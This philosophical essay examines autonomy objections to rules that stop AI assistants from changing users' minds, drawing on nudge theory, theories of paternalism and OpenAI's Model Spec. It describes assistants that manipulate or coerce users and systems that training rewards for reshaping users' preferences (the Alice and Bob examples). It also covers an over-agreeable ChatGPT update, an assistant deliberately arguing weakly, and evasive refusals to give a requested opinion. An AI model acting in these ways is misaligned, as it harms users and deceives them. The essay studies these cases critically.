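# Autonomy-based objections to blocking AI assistants from changing users' minds

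## What it means to block an assistant's influence, and where the objection comes from

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people consult in ordinary language for information, advice or help with a task. Their answers can change what people believe and want. Developers, regulators and researchers fear that assistants will do this by manipulation, and have proposed safeguards. Some rule out only trickery, but others aim to stop an assistant from changing users' minds at all. The second kind invites an objection based on autonomy, which roughly means governing one's life by one's own beliefs and values. The objection is that such a safeguard can wrong the people it protects by taking away a decision about their own minds.

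*Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave, illustrates the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" with an example. A user assumes that the Earth is flat. The assistant answers that the scientific consensus is otherwise and asks why he brings it up, but he insists. OpenAI marked as ideal the reply "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" It marked as worse a reply telling him that he holds a misconception. OpenAI asked the public for comments on this principle in particular, and it has since revised the guidelines.

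Now suppose the user instead writes that he has believed for years that the Earth is flat, that he is losing friends over it, and that he would like the assistant to talk him out of it. An assistant that followed the 2024 default strictly would still answer that it is not there to persuade. That answer, which was courteous to a user who wanted to keep his opinion, is a strange response to a request for help changing it.

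### Kinds of influence

This debate requires a broad definition of influence that includes any effect an assistant has on what a user believes, wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it. One user's case can illustrate the main kinds. She exercises too little and uses an assistant to plan her week.

An assistant informs a user if it only tells her how much exercise doctors recommend. If it also argues that she should take up running because her heart would benefit, it engages in rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons and evidence they can assess. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example. The assistant nudges her if it drafts her calendar with three runs included, each of which she can delete with a tap.

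Manipulation deceives people, bypasses their judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant whose training rewards it for keeping users engaged. It doesn't mention the risks of too much exercise and sends pop-ups that play on users' worries about their looks, until they injure themselves. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative. An assistant with access to a user's private messages would coerce her if it threatened to forward them to her employer unless she renewed her subscription.

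These categories overlap. Informing people can also persuade them, since a well-chosen fact is often the best argument. Writers also disagree about what makes influence manipulative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes that the manipulator pursues a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, emphasize exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information in ways that degrade people's decision-making. The two accounts give different results when a user knows that an app is using her guilt to motivate her and goes for the run anyway. The app has manipulated her under the second account, because it exploited a weakness, but not under the first.

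Rational persuasion has the best reputation of the five, in a way better than just informing, because it treats the listener as someone who can follow an argument and reject it. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasons can still lead to harm when the listener lacks a crucial fact. For example, someone may persuade a carer to serve a nutritious meal to a child whose allergy neither of them knows about. Gabriel and colleagues also report the philosopher Akhlaghi's argument that even sound advice about choices that remake a person, such as becoming a parent, can intrude on her right to find out for herself who she will become. But these cases are exceptions, so a block that also stops rational persuasion needs a defence that a ban on manipulation does not.

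### Where a block can sit

An influence block is any measure that aims to stop an assistant from changing users' minds. It can take four forms. Developers can add an influence penalty to the training objective, the score that a system learns to raise. The penalty lowers that score the further the system shifts users' preferences from a baseline, typically how those preferences would have developed if the assistant had done nothing. Developers can also write a rule of behaviour, like OpenAI's default of 2024, and train the model to follow it. They can add a product filter, a separate program that checks each reply and withholds any that break the rule. Finally, legislators can outlaw certain kinds of influence and penalise companies whose systems exert it.

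Proposals at these four places differ considerably in scope. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sketch a training problem in which a system may pursue a person's well-being only within certain limits, including one on how much it shifts her preferences or beliefs. The filters that El-Sayed and colleagues discuss detect only manipulation. The European Union's AI Act is narrower still, at least in the wording that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 and Gabriel and colleagues quote. It bans a technique only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

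A user who wants a blunt argument would lose a lot under a rule against trying to change anyone's mind, but nothing under the European ban. The autonomy objection is therefore strongest against broad blocks, and it is weak when presented as a case against all protection from manipulation.

Some safeguards block nothing. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that leaves the assistant's words intact but labels manipulative tactics and the hidden incentive each may serve. In their experiment, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. People who saw the labels shifted their beliefs toward that aim 78 percent less than people who did not. This is a single experiment with a model set up to manipulate, so it provides little evidence about influence that nobody designed. Still, if warnings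 can provide much of the protection, a block that also removes wanted influence is harder to justify.

### Why anyone blocks

Blocking is motivated by a worry about what training can reward. Suppose developers train an assistant to maximise its users' satisfaction over months. The assistant can do this by giving users what they already want, or by changing their wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. Training can reward changing users' wants even if nobody intended it to.

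*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health pleases her more than steadily encouraging her to eat vegetables, so it soothes her and supports her bad habits. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this result when she made her first request.

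In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy material, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The first showing scores −100 because Bob, before he changes, dislikes it. Every later showing scores +100 because by then he wants more. Over any run of more than two steps, a system that maximises the total score will convert him. This toy example demonstrates an incentive, not the behaviour of any actual product. But Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks with reinforcement learning are already optimised for roughly this kind of total, since each click records what the user wants at that moment, after any influence the system has already had on him.

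Nobody can yet dependably identify the bad cases of influence in order to block only those. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that act on people's behalf, concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Similar interventions can be fine or objectionable depending on whose interests they serve and what the user understands, and a filter that reads only the text of a reply cannot detect either. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a human fitness coach who tries to get a client to exercise both by citing good science and by shaming his body. Asking the client whether he is happy with the result does not settle whether the influence was acceptable, because, as Kanwal and Tran observe, a system that satisfies people's stated preferences may be respecting them or may have shaped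 what they came to want.

Good influence is even harder to separate from bad in conversation with a machine. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an assistant can adjust its tactics to each answer the user gives and can work in steps too small to notice over a long exchange, while there are far too many conversations for people to review. They conclude that precaution is warranted. Developers who cannot separate good influence from bad, and cannot count on noticing their mistakes, may prefer to block both. Many people would then lose good influence that they wanted. El-Sayed and colleagues also mention widespread demand for persuasive techniques in educational coaching, weight management and learning new skills.

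### The nudge debate and its reversal

The arguments on both sides are older than chatbots, and many come from a dispute that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein started in 2003. Paternalism usually means overriding or bypassing a person's judgement about a matter that is theirs to decide, for their own good. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, used the word more broadly, calling a policy paternalistic if whoever selects it aims to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. Libertarian paternalism does this while leaving people free to choose otherwise.

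Their example is the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put something first. She could choose the order she thinks best for the customers, choose at random, or choose the order that would make them as obese as possible, and few people would recommend the last two. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, a longer companion article, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) consider a convinced anti-paternalist who would tell her to give customers what they would choose on their own. They reply that this is often impossible, because customers whose choices depend on the order of the dishes have no firm preference for her to follow.

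The cafeteria line is an example of choice architecture, which means arranging the setting in which people make choices, with the effects on those choices in mind. A nudge is choice architecture that steers people predictably while leaving every option open and easy to take. Sunstein's *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2016) counts reminders, warnings and satellite navigation as nudges, but not taxes, subsidies or fines. Nudges can have large effects, and Thaler and Sunstein cite a study by Madrian and Shea of American retirement plans, in which initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent once employers enrolled workers automatically and let them opt out.

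*Nudge* (2008) describes the goal as making choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Much of the defence of nudging rests on that phrase. The planner may steer, but the chooser's own standards decide whether the result is good, much as a navigation system gives directions to a place the driver has picked. The phrase doesn't specify when choosers make this judgment, and Alice, if asked at the end, would say that her assistant had done well by her.

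Critics thought the freedom to opt out was not enough. A default works largely through inertia, so an employee's retirement plan may reflect the planner's judgement more than her own deliberation. Sunstein answers that people keep their agency as long as they keep their freedom of choice, and that they always exercise it in some setting. The public seems to agree partly with each side. Sunstein discusses a survey of 952 Swedes and Americans by Hagman and colleagues, in which majorities in both countries accepted six of eight nudges. But only 42.9 percent of the Americans accepted automatic registration as an organ donor, and only 45.7 percent accepted an automatic climate charge on air fares. Sunstein thinks people object when planners use their inertia against them on matters of moral weight or cost.

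In the nudge debate, autonomy was a reason to stop influencing people, whereas in the objection to influence blocks it is a reason to stop withholding influence from them. In both cases, the complaint is that someone who controls the setting has made a decision that belonged to the person in it. Refusing to steer someone who wants to be steered can also be paternalistic, and the nudge debate included an early example. An employer who wants to avoid steering workers can set no default and require each of them to choose a retirement plan, but Thaler and Sunstein pointed out that many workers do not want to choose, and asked whether employers should force them to.

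An assistant differs greatly from a cafeteria in that a user can tell it what kind of influence she wants, whereas diners do not discuss the order of the dishes with the staff. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) writes that persuasive machines revive the old question of when, if ever, it is right to influence another person's choices for their own good. Refusing influence to a user who asks for it raises the converse question of when it is right to refuse someone for their own good.

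The objection takes two forms, one of which concerns respect. A user who asks an assistant to argue with him, coach him or challenge him has made a decision about his own mind, and the block overrides it. This form applies only if the user wants the influence and that desire is his own. If the assistant led him to make the request, the block may be protecting the autonomy the objector cares about.

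The other form of the objection is that a block isn't neutral. When an assistant declines to influence a user, its reply or silence still affects what he believes and wants. For example, a user who believes the Earth is flat may become more confident if the assistant tells him that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. Kanwal and Tran call preventing AI systems from influencing human preferences "an implausible goal". If they are right, whoever installs a block has chosen one set of effects over another and owes users a reason for that choice. This form of the objection applies to every user, including those who never asked for anything, but it proves less, because it shows that a block affects users' minds without showing that the block is wrong.

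## Whether withholding influence can disrespect a person

People refuse one another's requests every day without disrespect, so anyone who objects on grounds of autonomy has to explain what is wrong with an assistant politely refusing to argue with a user who asks it to. The explanation depends on what autonomy is and what makes an act paternalistic, and philosophers disagree about both.

### Three accounts of autonomy

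According to one account, people are autonomous when they endorse the desires they act on. Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) contrasts an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't with an addict who is content to want it. The unwilling addict's wish is a second-order preference, or a preference about one's own preferences. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. A smoker uses this capacity when she asks an assistant to help her stop wanting cigarettes. If the assistant refuses, she keeps the capacity but has one fewer way to get rid of a desire she has rejected. The account gives no reason to pressure a smoker who is happy to smoke to quit.

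On another account, people are autonomous to the extent that they can recognise good reasons and adjust their beliefs and plans to them. Withholding a relevant argument from the smoker then reduces her autonomy somewhat, even if she never asked to hear it, because she has fewer reasons to consider. But this account gives little support to influence that doesn't work through reasons, such as an app that counts her smoke-free days so that she will hate to break the streak.

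Autonomy can also mean independence from other people's control. An assistant that declines to persuade the smoker usually leaves her in control of her own mind, and may protect her from a company that wants to control it. On this account, the refusal threatens her autonomy only if the company can largely decide which arguments reach her.

A case in Fox (2019), *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, shows how these accounts can conflict. Angus decides to quit smoking. His brother Malcolm expects him to fail, so every morning he buys up Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. Malcolm helps Angus get what he wants on reflection, which is good for his autonomy on the endorsement account. But he also bypasses Angus's judgement when he could have talked to him, and he takes over Angus's own plan. Fox considers this clear paternalism, although Malcolm violates none of Angus's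 rights. If Angus had asked Malcolm to buy up the cigarettes, most of the complaint would disappear. If Malcolm had refused that request, Angus would have kept his independence but probably gone on smoking.

### What counts as paternalism

Dworkin also wrote the best-known definition of paternalism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person treats another paternalistically if an act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the only motive is to do the other good. Dworkin admits that interference is the hardest condition to pin down. In one example, a father who doubts his daughter's financial sense leaves her share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in her interest. She had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin thinks the father doesn't interfere with her liberty or, on most views of autonomy, with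 her autonomy. Withholding information is clearly interference when the person has a right to it. A company that won't let its assistant argue with users resembles the father, since it withholds something users had no claim to.

Seana Shiffrin's 2000 definition of paternalism does not require interference. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* quotes it as behaviour, "whether through action or through omission", in which one person substitutes her own judgement or agency for another's, in a matter that is the other's to control, because she regards hers as in some respect superior. Cornell gives the example of a host who serves no dessert because he thinks his guests are getting fat. Nobody has a right to dessert, but the host is still being paternalistic, which he would not be if he were only saving money.

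Jonathan Quong's definition of paternalism, which Fox reports, is narrower than Shiffrin's in requiring benevolence. The paternalist must be trying to improve the other person's welfare or advance her interests or values. He must also be acting on a negative judgement about her ability to manage the situation well, assuming she has the relevant information. On Shiffrin's definition, a philosopher who takes over a colleague's badly phrased question at a conference acts paternalistically even if the philosopher only wants a good answer from the speaker.

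Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that a paternalist can override a person's judgement by withholding information, even though he goes on thinking just as he would have anyway. On Cholbi's account, she has compared what he will do if she speaks with what he will do if she stays silent, and has picked the outcome she thinks better for him. She is managing his reasoning either way. If Shiffrin, Quong and Cholbi are right, an influence block can be paternalistic, and whether it is depends largely on why the company installed it.

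### The argument and its premises

The objection from disrespect needs four premises:

1. What a user believes and wants is his own affair.
2. The user wants the influence.
3. The company withholds it because it thinks users cannot handle it.
4. Acting on that opinion, in a matter that is the user's own affair, disrespects him.

The closest published argument is in Galley (2026), *The Ethics of Persuasion*. In one example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. He wants to show her the evidence from his lecture, but decides she is incapable of weighing it and drops the subject. Galley thinks David treats her paternalistically, because he doesn't try to persuade her when he distrusts her capacity to engage with his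 reasons, and he takes himself to be the better judge of that capacity. Galley values persuasion mainly as a way of showing respect, so the objection doesn't depend on whether David would have changed her mind. The duty to persuade is only prima facie, meaning other considerations can outweigh it, and Galley limits it to moral and political matters.

Rebecca never asked for the evidence, so Galley's argument does not need the premise that she wants to be influenced. David also formed his opinion of Rebecca in particular, whereas a company writes its rules before any particular user turns up. A general rule does not single out any user as irrational, but it also gives users no chance to show that they can cope with an argument.

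Changing a user's mind often affects other people too. Rebecca's views on vaccines matter most to her child. If a man asks an assistant to talk him out of his scruples about taking revenge on a neighbour, the company can refuse for the neighbour's sake, without any opinion about the man's judgement. But nobody else needs protection when a man stops believing in a flat Earth or a woman gets over her fear of flying. A block broad enough to stop an assistant from helping them needs some other justification. A restriction can also be paternalistic even if it applies to companies instead of users. Dworkin classifies a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic, although it restricts manufacturers, because informed smokers consent to the harm. A law against persuasive assistants would be paternalistic for the same reason if its purpose were to protect users who had knowingly asked for persuasion.

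A user who only came for a recipe doesn't want the assistant to influence his views. Even an explicit request for influence settles the matter only if the user's consent is valid, which depends, for instance, on whether he understood what he was asking for.

The premise that the company distrusts its users is the weakest of the four. A company may block persuasion because it doesn't trust its assistant, just as a hospital can forbid a trainee to operate without having a low opinion of the patients. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI admitted faults in its product. An update had made the model too agreeable, and its 4o model had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The same announcement also expresses concern about vulnerable people in distress, which is partly a worry about users. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's guidelines,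 the *Model Spec*, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Blocking persuasion to avoid lawsuits may be selfish, but it isn't paternalistic.

Defenders of the objection can answer that an unreliable persuader is dangerous only to people who can't tell when it is misleading them, so distrust of the assistant involves some distrust of the user. Quong's definition partly blocks this answer because it concerns how well people would manage if they had the relevant information. Users mostly don't know what a company rewarded in training, and protecting people from a danger they cannot know about does not belittle their judgement. But the company could tell them about it. Dworkin recalls John Stuart Mill's traveller, who is about to cross a damaged bridge and doesn't understand the warnings. Soft paternalists would hold him back until they know he is aware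 of the danger, then let him cross if he still wants to. By that standard, distrust of the assistant justifies a block for uninformed users, and a warning should be enough for the rest.

Warnings may not be enough, because a person who knows that an assistant flatters him can still enjoy and believe the flattery. If the company thinks that nobody, including its own staff, can reliably resist a skilled persuader, it claims no superiority over its users, and Shiffrin's definition of paternalism arguably no longer fits. Quong's definition still fits because it requires only a negative judgement about the other person's ability. Quong leaves out the comparison because a paternalist may think someone lacks willpower without thinking he has more of it himself.

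Cornell doubts that motives can decide the matter. Legislators may vote for a motorcycle helmet law to save riders, save money or please donors, so there may be no single intention behind it. The same is presumably true of a rule that lawyers, engineers and executives drafted together. Cornell looks instead at what an act expresses. A park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens can accidentally insult climbers if the sign seems to imply that the authorities know better. Fox objects that, on this view, any act a stranger could reasonably misread as paternalistic would count as paternalism. But Cornell's example suggests that a company should give its reasons for limiting what its assistant says. A user who hears only that the assistant is "not here to persuade" may well conclude that the company thinks he is gullible. He is less likely to conclude this if the company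 explains that the assistant is a poor judge of such questions and tends to agree with whoever is talking.

Whether refusing to persuade users disrespects them depends on the definition of paternalism. One argument that it doesn't is that no company owes anyone persuasion. This argument nearly succeeds on Dworkin's definition, because a refusal interferes with nothing the user had a claim to. It fails on Shiffrin's, because she holds that a paternalistic motive shows disrespect even when the act violates no separate right. On her view, a host who withholds dessert for his guests' own good insults them, even though he owed them no dessert.

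David Enoch, as Fox reports him, denies that people have a moral claim to be thought well of. In Fox's example, someone who refuses to admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does not insult her. People can demand to be treated as equals who run their own lives. So a company doesn't wrong its users by concluding from evidence that many of them reason badly about, say, investments, but it does if it then takes over decisions that are theirs. Declining to argue is a borderline case because the user has decided to hear the arguments, and the company has decided only that he won't hear them from its product.

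How much a block limits a user depends on where else he can go. OpenAI gives outside developers wide freedom to restrict assistants built on its models, partly because it expects overly restrictive ones to do worse "in an open market". That works as long as users can switch. If a few companies supplied nearly every assistant and all adopted the same block, they would together determine what help people can get. Users who want arguments would still have libraries, search engines, friends, and models they can download. A patient coach who is available at midnight and knows their circumstances is much harder to replace, especially for people who can't afford a human one. Users' dependence therefore gives them a serious complaint against an industry-wide block on coaching, but only a weak one against a single company whose assistant won't debate. Dependence also makes those few companies' influence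 more dangerous, which is a reason to keep the block.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives only a reason against blocking, which other reasons could outweigh. Cholbi thinks that calling an act paternalistic is a powerful but not decisive objection to it. He considers paternalism worse when it shows more mistrust or interferes with a power more central to a person's identity. By that measure, refusing to discuss a man's religion with him is worse than refusing to recommend running shoes. Fox adds that real concern for the person makes paternalism less insulting, because it acknowledges that he matters.

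Whether an assistant withholds influence openly also matters. Cornell compares two husbands whose wives work too much. One cancels his wife's Friday meeting and more or less drags her off sailing. The other claims to respect his wife's choices, but hides her phone where she will forget it and arranges the home office so that it is hard to work in. Cornell finds the second husband's behaviour more objectionable, even though it involves less force. An assistant that agrees to argue and then deliberately gives a weak case treats the user much as the second husband treats his wife, while one that openly declines to argue at least lets the user look elsewhere.

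### Unwanted arguments and welcome nudges

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons, and not only withholding them, can be disrespectful. Offering reasons can be paternalistic when it stems from distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are hers to handle. For example, a woman might tell an assistant that she has accepted a job and ask for help with her resignation letter, only to get five considerations she may have overlooked. Even if each is sound, she could reasonably feel that the assistant took her for someone who changes jobs without thinking.

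Galley answers that Tsai's examples are paternalistic because of features unrelated to persuasion as a method. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, another reply, accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will. This explanation suits assistants well because it makes the user's request decisive. Unlike the woman with the resignation letter, the man who asks an assistant to attack his belief in a flat Earth wants a debate, so refusing him goes against his will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, which roughly means interfering with someone's inquiry to improve what she ends up believing. A block could also fit that description. If a student wants the best case against her thesis and gets a balanced summary because the developer thinks balance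 is better for her, the developer has redirected her inquiry.

Tsai's point therefore supports blocking only unrequested persuasion about personal decisions. It does not justify refusing people who ask, or keeping quiet about every unwelcome fact. If the new employer had just gone bankrupt, the woman would surely want to know before she resigned.

Other users want help that doesn't involve argument. Sunstein claims that nudges can promote autonomy and "might be indispensable" for it. He relies on Chris Mills, who defines autonomy as the capacity to determine and pursue one's own conception of the good according to one's own will. People who can't work out how to complete a pension form, or who forget their bills, are less able to do this. A reminder or a well-chosen default helps them do what they already intended. Mills requires that a nudge serve the person's own goals, be easy to opt out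 of, and be public and transparent. He also warns that selective framing of information can threaten autonomy, because it may fail to treat people as competent choosers.

An assistant that books a user's runs because she asked it to easily meets these conditions. Blocking the booking because it would change what she feels like doing on a Tuesday evening harms her autonomy by making it harder for her to live as she has decided to. But the block isn't disrespectful in itself, just as a driver whose car has no satellite navigation may get lost without anyone having insulted him. Sunstein shows that autonomy can suffer when nobody nudges, but whether withholding help is disrespectful still depends on why it is withheld.

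### Should I break up with him?

The October 2025 *Model Spec* contains a case that tests these ideas. A user who isn't sure they like their partner anymore asks whether to break up. OpenAI approves a reply that begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks what felt different when things started to change. It rejects a reply that says yes and claims that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over. According to OpenAI's notes, the approved reply supports the user's autonomy in big life decisions, while the rejected one "answers the question for the user".

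OpenAI is much more permissive about politics in the same document. When a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should argue for taxes. A reply like the one OpenAI marked as ideal in 2024 now counts as a violation. So the company now allows most persuasion on request but doesn't want the assistant to give a verdict on a user's relationship. In its August 2025 announcement, OpenAI said more bluntly that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" to a relationship question of this kind and should help the user think it through.

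As a first reply, the approved answer is respectful. The assistant has only two sentences about the relationship to go on, and a sensible friend would also ask what had happened. Declining to judge on so little evidence implies nothing about the user's competence. There is also good reason to distrust the assistant here, because a model that tends to agree with people will probably give her the answer that "I'm not sure I like him anymore" suggests she is leaning towards, and present it as independent advice. The rejected reply is no better, because its argument is very weak: many people in good relationships have wondered whether to leave.

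The case gets harder if she goes on to describe two years of broken promises, answers every question, and then writes that she has done enough thinking and wants the assistant's opinion. The assistant now has less reason to say that it knows too little to give one. If it repeats that only she can decide, it tells her something she knows and hasn't disputed. She asked for an opinion, which would leave the decision with her. The note that the rejected reply "answers the question for the user" conflates giving an opinion with making the decision. Unlike the workers who would rather not pick a retirement plan, she has to choose in any case, but an assistant that insists on more reflection still imposes a way of choosing that she has turned down.

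The best argument for withholding an opinion is that she might simply do as she is told. Galley says that someone who tells a listener "believe this because of that", without caring whether she sees the connection, invites blunt deference and isn't persuading her. A persuader who expects the listener to follow the reasons can still go wrong by leaving her no room to argue back. The rejected reply has both faults. An assistant could avoid them by saying that, from what she has described, leaving looks like the better choice, mainly because he has broken the same promise four times. It could add that it has heard only her side and ask her to say where this seems wrong.

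OpenAI placed the example under a heading that users cannot override, although it says it prefers rules they can override, to "avoid being paternalistic". Some users who ask this question are in distress or already rely on the assistant too much, and a company that cannot identify them has a reason to be careful with everyone. That reason supports asking questions before giving an opinion. It is much weaker support for never giving one to a user who has answered the questions and still wants to hear it, and giving her the approved reply at that point is evasive.

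## The argument that not influencing is itself a choice

A company that trains its assistant to withhold opinions can still affect what users decide. Suppose a man who has been offered a risky back operation asks an assistant whether to have it, and it replies that it can't advise him. He was already leaning towards the operation, he has heard no argument against it, and he books it the next day. The company may say that it left his mind alone. But if it knew that most people in his position would do the same, it can hardly deny having a part in the result, because it chose this reply over others and knew roughly what each would lead to.

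### What is inevitable and what isn't

This argument comes from the defence of nudging. Thaler and Sunstein argued that since some dish has to come first in a cafeteria line, the director might as well choose an order that does people good. An employer who enrols only the workers who ask to join a retirement plan has also chosen a default, since "no law of nature" sets a silent worker's contribution at zero. Thaler and Sunstein suspect that when an arrangement seems free of paternalism, it is usually because it looks so natural that people overlook its effects.

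In their longer article, Sunstein and Thaler give a medical example that fits the man with the bad back. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than if they hear that 10 percent are dead. An assistant that gives the man the figure has to word it somehow. Sunstein and Thaler call the anti-paternalist position "a literal nonstarter" because nobody can avoid affecting people's choices in such cases.

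Critics accepted that settings affect choices but denied that this entitles anyone to steer them. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff pointed out in 2012 that a government which decides it has no business improving people's welfare through such designs isn't acting paternalistically, whatever effects its designs have. Hausman and Welch, in a 2010 essay quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), grant that shaping choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they see an important difference between choices that are shaped on purpose and choices that aren't, even if people's weaknesses distort both equally. They write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another." Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls a relation in which some people can impose their will on others "alien control", and thinks governments can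 nudge without it if they do so transparently and under democratic control.

Loose wording caused part of this dispute. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, point out that defenders of nudging had treated paternalism, nudging and choice architecture as almost interchangeable when calling them inevitable. Paternalism is clearly avoidable. In an example they borrow from *Nudge*, Carolyn, who directs food services for a group of schools, could arrange the food to raise profits, or at random, instead of for the students' good. Nudging isn't inevitable either, because she could move the desserts so far away that students could no longer easily get them. Only the effects of the setting are inevitable, which the critics never denied.

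The critics have the stronger argument so far. A company that blocks its assistant from changing users' minds can concede that the assistant's replies affect users and still insist that it isn't trying to shift their views in any direction.

### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles rescue the inevitability argument by adding a condition about knowledge. In their version, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict what customers will take under each available layout, including the one she would have if she changed nothing. A customer who recognises her layout from a magazine article complains that she is manipulating him. She answers that she had to pick some layout and had a fairly good idea how each would steer people. Ivanković and Moles think this answers the complaint because, although she is responsible for which layout she chose, it makes little sense to blame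 her for choosing one at all.

Naïve Bill has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and knows the effects of only one layout. If he manages a cafeteria and uses that layout, the same customer has a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have refrained from using it. Both managers control where the food goes, but controlling what customers do as a result also requires knowing the layout's effects. Carolyn knows them whichever layout she chooses, while Bill knows them only if he uses the one he learned.

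Then the customer organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put up nearly the same layout. Her successor James, who knows as much as she did, sees what effect it will have and happily leaves it in place. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has just as much reason to complain about James as he had about Carolyn. If so, people who can reliably predict the effects of every option, including doing nothing, control the outcome whether or not they rearrange anything, and it makes little moral difference which they do.

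The conclusion doesn't settle which way people's choices should be shaped. It removes the objection that someone has shaped them at all, but every objection to what the shaping promotes remains. The customer can still object that Carolyn is pushing the most profitable dishes or that she gives no reasons he could accept. He just can't favour another layout on the grounds that nobody designed it.

A lot depends on how accurate the predictions must be. Ivanković and Moles set a fairly low standard. Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which option a change will promote most and which it will hold back most, but she can make occasional mistakes and doesn't have to quantify her predictions. She does have to know her customers as well as the science. In a community of meat eaters, she puts the vegan dish in the second most prominent spot, because customers would notice the steering and resist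 it if the dish were in the most prominent one.

She also only needs to predict what happens across the whole group. Casino designers know that most gamblers will leave with less money than they brought, even if they don't know whether a particular woman will stay at the roulette table. But knowing the effects of only some options doesn't make control unavoidable. Ivanković and Moles imagine Bridget, who can predict the effects of several layouts but not the rest. She can still avoid controlling her customers by choosing a layout whose effects she can't predict.

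### Three ways out

One objection is that people can resist the effects of a setting by thinking. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell noted that asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken framing effects like the one about survival rates. Ivanković and Moles don't dispute this, but they doubt that it lasts. Carolyn puts up posters about how layouts influence people, and Jeff, a high school senior, reads them for several days. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life, stops noticing the posters, and the layout affects his lunch again. Nobody can reflect on every choice, so the warning labels that Smith and colleagues tested in a chat interface might also become less effective once users have seen them every day for a year.

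Another way to avoid the choice is to bar anyone who understands the effects of layouts from managing a cafeteria, so that nobody controls those effects. Ivanković and Moles reply that such a ban becomes harder to enforce as knowledge of behaviour spreads, and that it would leave people exposed to their own weaknesses or to businesses that exploit them.

Randomising would also leave nobody in control, but it is hard to say what a random park would look like, or how a doctor could randomise the way she presents options to a patient who has asked for help. A truly random cafeteria layout might also put iron-enriched food where people with haemochromatosis, whose organs are damaged by excess iron, are likely to pick it. Carolyn could rule out harmful layouts first, but then she would be choosing layouts for their effects, and she might as well rule out the useless ones too.

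Ivanković and Moles concede that the choice architect can sometimes be removed, so their argument holds only where removal is inconceivable or where someone with the relevant knowledge stays in charge. They add in a footnote that artificial intelligence might one day eliminate the role, though this seemed far off to them. This has partly happened with AI assistants, since no employee decides how a particular reply is worded. But people still decide what behavior training rewards, and they may know a good deal about what effects that will have.

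### Two defences that don't depend on prediction

Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, concedes more to the critics but makes a stronger claim. He agrees that designers can avoid intentional nudging, for instance by planning a park only for beauty and cost. If they choose a Zen garden and it happens to inspire meditation, he thinks the critics will have no objection as long as that effect played no part in the choice. But he sees nothing wrong with the intention to influence people in itself. He finds nothing suspect, for example, in picking the more alarming of two warning signs for a power station because it will make people more careful. Grill concludes that no artificial setting is morally neutral. If someone could change it at no cost, leaving it alone needs a justification just as changing it does.

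Grill allows that untouched wilderness may be special because nobody made it to influence anyone, and that the same may be true of places built with no thought of the people now in them. Neither case covers an AI assistant, because its developers trained it to talk to users. On Grill's account, they therefore can't justify a reply just by saying it was the default.

*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (Pedersen, 2022) answers the charge that choice architects substitute their own judgement for other people's. Pedersen argues that since choice architects will contribute to people's choices whatever they do, they may consider which choices they want to contribute to, and that this decision is often within their own legitimate sphere of control. For example, a shopkeeper who would rather not help people smoke can keep cigarettes out of sight without taking over anyone's decision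 about smoking.

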